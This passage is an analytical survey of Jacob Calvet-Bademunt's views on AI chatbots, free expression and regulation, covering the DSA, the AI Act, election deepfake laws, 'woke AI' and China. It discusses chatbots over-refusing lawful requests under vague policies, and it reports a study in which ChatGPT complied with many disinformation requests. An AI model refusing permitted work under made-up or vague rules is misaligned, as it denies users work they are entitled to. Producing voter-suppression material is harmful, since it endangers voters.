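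A more practical argument for clear rules is that they help a company resist pressure from governments. If an official presses a company to suppress a lawful opinion, a vague ban on "misinformation" gives the company no specific rule to cite in refusing. This argument does not depend on whether the treaty binds companies, and it may be the most persuasive one for a company's lawyers.

Other scholars doubt that human rights law is ready to be applied to AI. The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds that little effective work has been done to adapt it, and sees a case for a new international bill of rights for AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published an essay arguing that human rights tools need to address collective and cumulative harms to offer more than "a veneer of accountability". Calvet-Bademunt's criteria are open to that criticism because they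 test one rule at a time. A company could pass with a well-drafted policy while its model kept refusing requests for reasons that nobody outside the company could see.

The same treaty can also support different demands. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) treats a model's failure to correct a false political claim as a threat to the public's right to information. Calvet-Bademunt's team would agree about plain factual questions, to which its 2025 chapter says a chatbot may give the most reliable answer. The disagreement is over what a chatbot should do when a user asks it to argue a doubtful case.

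Companies also have speech interests. In the United States, FIRE, the free-speech group where Mchangama is a senior fellow, argues that the First Amendment protects AI output from government control. If so, it may also protect a company's choice not to produce something. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama accepted in 2024 that companies have their own freedom of expression and business considerations. Their proposal does not conflict with that freedom because it asked for voluntary commitments and regular published reviews.

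They pressed companies anyway because, they argued, the market was concentrated and left users with few alternatives. One might expect that argument from a former competition lawyer, but the evidence for it has weakened. Even in 2024 one of the five chatbots answered 93% of the prompts, and by 2025 four of the eight answered more than 90%, so users who disliked one company's caution could switch to another's chatbot.

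The hardest objection is that some refusals prevent real harm. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT complied in 44.4% of cases when researchers sent it 18 requests for disinformation and censorship material, including voter-suppression content and plans for networks of fake accounts. On that evidence, the model refused too little. Calvet-Bademunt has never argued against all limits, and both reports accept safeguards against serious crimes. On hate speech, he and Mchangama argued in 2024 that a chatbot is less dangerous than a social network because its answer goes only to the person who asked. They concluded that most limits should apply where people publish rather than where they write.

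That works well for a private question but less well for a Facebook post, which a user normally intends to publish. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt warned that AI's role in selecting information could affect freedom of thought. But the chatbots of 2024 supplied nearly all the arguments he and Mchangama asked for and mostly refused to turn them into posts, so a user could still have got the arguments and written the post themselves. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama answered that such refusals limit users' autonomy and treat widely held opinions as unacceptable. For most of the refusals they counted, that is a better argument than the right to information.

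## Positions on AI and platform regulation

Calvet-Bademunt criticizes both governments and AI companies for rules that leave harms undefined, which he says makes it easy to suppress lawful opinions. He first made this criticism about the Digital Services Act (DSA), in articles for Tech Policy Press, a website on technology and democracy.

Some of these were news digests. The Future of Free Speech lists four, covering July 2023 to July 2024, on how the European Commission was enforcing the DSA. In the last one, Calvet-Bademunt reported that LinkedIn had turned off a feature that let advertisers target members of particular LinkedIn groups. The Commission had also urged six countries, including Spain and Sweden, to give their national DSA regulators full powers.

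### The case against X

In July 2024 the Commission sent X, Elon Musk's social network, its preliminary findings that X was breaking the DSA, the first such findings sent to any company. In *DSA Showdown* (2024), Calvet-Bademunt rejected both the claim by some news outlets that the Commission had charged X with letting disinformation spread unchecked and Musk's claim that it had offered him an "illegal secret deal" to censor users quietly.

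The Commission had opened its investigation on five subjects, and the findings covered three. Article 25 of the DSA forbids interfaces that deceive users, and the Commission thought X's blue checkmark deceived them because anyone could pay for "verified" status. Article 39 requires a searchable archive of advertisements. Article 40 requires platforms to give researchers access to data. X made this access difficult through its terms of service and high fees.

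The findings left out Article 16, on how platforms handle reports of illegal content, and Articles 34 and 35, which worried Calvet-Bademunt most. Those two articles require the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse, public security and free speech, so platforms have to balance conflicting aims. The Commission was still investigating "information manipulation" on X, and he urged it to proceed with extreme care.

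The supposed secret deal was the DSA's commitments procedure, in which a company offers binding measures to settle a case. EU antitrust law has a similar procedure. Calvet-Bademunt saw a risk that companies would promise to restrict more speech than the law requires, but he pointed out that the procedure is legal and that the Commission must publish its decision.

In *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024), the Commission defended its case by saying that transparency and accountability in content moderation and advertising were central to the DSA. X did not settle, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) explain in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that €40 million of this was for failures on researchers' access to data. Among other things, X had defined too narrowly who counted as a researcher. In July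 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these breaches. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the plan will help outsiders monitor the platform's effects on society.

It is hard to call this outcome censorship, since X has to disclose more and the plan does not concern the removal of posts. Calvet-Bademunt has called the DSA's transparency rules welcome. His fears concerned Articles 34 and 35, which the fine did not test.

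### Chatbots under a law for platforms

In May 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Joan Barata, a human rights lawyer, examined whether the DSA applied to chatbots in *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act*. The law covers services that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's material. They concluded that a standalone chatbot fitted none of these categories because it composes new text. But they noted that chatbots able to search the web were becoming hard to distinguish from search engines.

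The Commission later used that route when it designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" in August 2026. This class covers services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include reducing systemic risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights. Henrik Alexandersson, a Swedish blogger and critic of internet regulation, expects OpenAI to choose whatever is easiest to defend to officials, such as favouring official sources in answers about elections (*EU tar kontrollen över AI med DSA*, 2026).

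Calvet-Bademunt and Barata also objected to the Commission's role in enforcing the rules. The Commission is a political body, and its AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models under the AI Act, belongs to the same department that enforces the DSA. Their main example was Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Breton sent letters to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The Future of Free Speech and 27 other organisations complained that he had confused illegal content with disinformation, which is generally lawful. Politico later reported, citing unnamed officials, that Breton had wanted investigations into how X was handling the conflict, and got them within weeks.

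### Fear of AI in elections

In *The AI Election Panic* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt argued that exaggerated fears about AI in the 2024 elections had encouraged laws that restrict political speech. He relied partly on the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in Britain, France, the EU or the United States. Two Princeton researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, had also examined 78 cases of AI use in elections. Half involved no deception, and most of the deceptive material reached people already inclined to believe it. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay later reached the similar conclusion that traditional influences had overshadowed AI.

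By September 2024, 19 American states had laws on AI in political campaigns. Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording, before an election with intent to "injure" a candidate or "influence" the result. Nearly all campaigning is meant to influence the result, so the "influence" condition excludes very little. Many of these laws lack an exception for satire.

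A federal judge blocked one such law in California, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in December 2025 Calvet-Bademunt reported that a court had struck it down. In his October 2026 article for The Conversation, which Honolulu Civil Beat republished as *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, he still gives California and Hawaii as examples of states that have banned deceptive AI content about candidates around elections.

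Calvet-Bademunt would rather governments taught people to assess what they see, gave researchers better data and used existing laws on fraud and defamation. He is lukewarm about mandatory labels because malicious users can evade them.

The public is more worried about AI's effect on elections. In a poll by FIRE, 60% of voters said AI content threatened elections more than government regulation of it did. But when asked to choose, 47% preferred protecting free speech and 37% preferred stopping deceptive content. FIRE itself campaigns for free speech, and the two results show how much the answers depend on the wording of the question.

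The 2024 evidence also concerns much weaker AI than voters encounter now. Calvet-Bademunt acknowledged that the conclusions might need updating and might not hold for local elections. Some incidents were serious even if they did not change any result. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. A narrowly worded ban, of the kind he recommends to AI companies, would cover those calls while still allowing parody.

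### Comparing governments

The first edition of *That Violates My Policies*, the 2025 report that also tested chatbots, compared AI law in six jurisdictions. To choose them, The Future of Free Speech (2025) considered a Stanford University ranking of countries' AI activity along with geography, population and political freedom. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) drafted the chapters on the EU and the United States, and outside experts contributed on the other countries. They looked at AI laws and at older rules on subjects such as copyright, defamation, hate speech and explicit content, with international human rights law as the benchmark. The Future of Free Speech then ranked the six from most to least protective of speech:

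| Rank | Jurisdiction | In its favour | Main concerns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | United States | First Amendment; few limits on AI content | Differing state laws, including on political deepfakes |
| 2 | European Union | Strong rights charters | Broad hate speech rules; undefined "systemic risk" |
| 3 | Brazil | Strong constitutional protection | More interventionist regulation; a vague AI bill |
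| 4 | South Korea | A new AI law that tries to balance regulation and risk | Strict use of defamation law |
| 5 | India | A framework that promotes access and participation | Removal of lawful speech; selective enforcement |
| 6 | China | None listed | Censorship in advance; compulsory "socialist core values" |

The gap between China and the rest is clear, but the order in the middle depends on how different authors judged very different legal systems. It is also debatable whether a strict defamation law in force should count for more than a vague bill that Brazil had not yet passed.

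In late 2025 The Future of Free Speech announced that it would add more countries, including Sweden. The 2026 edition focuses on what governments do, and the think tank's short notice of it contains no ranking. Calvet-Bademunt says the two editions cover 12 countries and regions in total, which implies six new ones. He reports that governments often control AI output through existing rules, such as national security laws or bans on propaganda against the state, rather than new AI laws. Comparing only AI laws would therefore miss many of the restrictions.

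He also warns that American voters may get answers shaped by foreign governments, because many companies apply the same policies worldwide. The Oversight Board offers some support for this in *An Export We Don't Want*. It says that models that extend one country's restrictions to users elsewhere could in effect practise "censorship-by-proxy", although its test did not establish why the models refused.

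### The EU chapter of 2026

Legal Theory Blog's *Calvet-Bademunt on AI and Free Expression in the EU* (2026) lists him as the sole author of the new edition's EU chapter and recommends it. The chapter considers the AI Act together with the EU's rules on digital services, data protection and copyright, and applies them to elections, hate speech, defamation, minors, explicit content and surveillance.

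Calvet-Bademunt has a mixed view of how European law protects free expression. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights give strong written protection, even to ideas that offend or shock. The AI Act contains two bans he considers good for free expression. One stops the indiscriminate scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and the other stops police from identifying people in real time by their faces or other physical features. The bans affect speech indirectly, since people may stay away from a demonstration if they expect the police to identify everyone there. The second ban has exceptions, for example when police are looking for a missing person or trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

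Calvet-Bademunt thinks Europe has been too quick to justify restrictions on contentious speech, particularly under hate speech rules, and that courts have often failed to correct this. He also objects to provisions that mix concrete risks with loosely defined concerns about disinformation and harm to society. He expects such provisions to cause misguided enforcement, legal uncertainty and self-censorship.

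That description fits the AI Act's duty on systemic risk, which he has criticised since 2024. The duty applies to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the law defines to include foreseeable harm to public health, public security or "the society as a whole".

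A user might ask a chatbot for a fierce but lawful post against immigration. One such post harms nobody, but the developer has to consider the combined effect of millions. A voluntary code of practice is supposed to clarify this duty, but it lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content among the possible risks, and Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) complain that these terms are too vague to help. The company's lawyers cannot tell whether the Commission would object to such posts. If they guess wrong, the company may face a penalty, whereas a refusal would only annoy a user. The safest choice is to train the model to decline or to tone the post down, which makes the opinion harder for the user to express even though no government has banned it.

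This is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt it. The law counts harm to fundamental rights, which include freedom of expression, as a systemic risk, so a company that suppressed too much speech would in theory be creating such a risk. His early examples of political pressure came from the DSA rather than the AI Act. And in his tests, the chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic refused much less in 2025 than in early 2024, although the EU had adopted the AI Act in between.

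His demands have nevertheless grown. In 2024 and early 2025, he mostly asked the Commission to enforce the two laws carefully. By November 2025, he and Mchangama wanted the EU to narrow or remove the systemic-risk provisions in both. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* describes a study with a milder approach that would reduce friction between the EU's digital laws while keeping their safeguards.

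The EU's 2026 update to the AI Act added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to another article by Alexandersson, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (2026). Alexandersson finds it unclear how far the ban applies to people who distribute open models. It still fits Calvet-Bademunt's criteria much better than the systemic-risk duty does, because it specifies both the conduct and the victim.

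### "Woke AI" and the Dutch warning

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the AI models federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* quotes his reason: "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models." A more sober defence is that the government, as a customer, may decide what it pays for.

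Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt criticized the campaign in an October article for MSNBC. They wrote that the administration was pressing private companies to adopt its definition of acceptable views, as it had done with broadcasters and universities. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) also described a threat to free speech.

Two months later, in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) judged the order itself more mildly. They found its operative sections "largely reasonable" because these cover only the government's purchases and suppliers can comply mainly by disclosing information. They were concerned instead about informal pressure. When a reporter asked Trump whether Meta had relaxed its moderation rules because of his threats against Mark Zuckerberg, he answered, "Probably." In *Trump's "Woke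 AI" Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, the R Street Institute likewise credits the order with flexibility but expects it to create costs for developers.

The administration later went beyond purchasing and ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". In July 2026, The Future of Free Speech told the FTC that a proposed policy on "suppression of accuracy in AI systems" would violate the First Amendment.

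Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama saw the same impulse in the Netherlands. Eight days before the October 2025 general election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which had tested four chatbots, warned that chatbots were "unreliable and clearly biased" when giving voting advice, as The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reported. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) explains that the authority compared chatbots with established online voting guides, and cites a survey in which 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for such advice, against 5.9% of those 55 and older. The authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said nobody could verify how the chatbots worked and asked developers to prevent their use for voting advice, according to Firstpost's *Don't let AI chatbots tell you how to vote*.

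In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Calvet-Bademunt and his co-author argued that Dutch and American officials were complaining that chatbots did not produce the political content they wanted. They questioned why chatbots should have to be more neutral than the partisan newspapers Europeans read, and who would measure that neutrality. They instead proposed a wide choice of competing models, including open-source ones.

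The comparison is only partly fair. A newspaper's readers usually know its politics. A voter who describes her views to a chatbot and asks which party matches them wants a correct answer, and naming the wrong party is a mistake. More competition would not help her much if the competing models made similar mistakes. Warning voters about such mistakes restricts nobody's speech. The criticism of what the regulator did next is stronger. It suggested that the advice might breach the AI Act and sent its findings to the Commission.

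### China and the question of one standard

The Lawfare article is most critical of China. The country's main regulation on generative AI requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to restrict content that might subvert state power or encourage secession. It also requires training data to be "true" and "objective" but forbids data that would produce models that harm China's image. The legal scholar Ge Chen, who wrote the report's China chapter, concludes that developers have to exclude politically sensitive material before training. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call the result censorship by design.

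They were also concerned about exports. In July 2025 China published a plan for global AI governance that describes AI as a "public good for the international community". They urged democracies to offer an alternative centred on free expression. At a conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for a "people-centered approach" to AI, according to The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, which regards China's campaign on AI governance as largely self-serving.

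Other scholars consider this picture of China too simple. Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* summarises research by Xuechen Chen and Lu Xu, who argue that companies and social actors shape China's AI safeguards along with the central government. This is a useful correction about who makes the rules, but it does little to answer the complaint about their content, because companies must still censor even if they helped write the rules.

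In an article by the journalist Ruth Green, a Polish minister says that free speech "belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence". This more basic objection applies to everything Calvet-Bademunt says about governments. His position, however, relies on people's right to seek and receive information through any medium. That right belongs to the person reading a chatbot's answer, so his position does not require chatbots to have rights.

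Calvet-Bademunt applies much the same test to friendly governments as to hostile ones. He criticises the EU for leaving "systemic risk" vague, and Colorado for a law that doesn't define "harmful" chatbot content. He rejects demands from both the White House and European regulators that AI be neutral. He also defended the Commission against Musk's accusation, which he thought was wrong.

He is less consistent about how much speech a country should protect. In his reports, he prefers international human rights law to the First Amendment, yet in the Lawfare article he asks democracies to protect contentious speech "in line with the First Amendment". The two standards differ most on hate speech. Article 20 of the UN treaty he relies on requires states to prohibit incitement to hatred, and the United States ratified the treaty with a reservation on that point. A ranking that followed the treaty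 closely might not have put the United States first.
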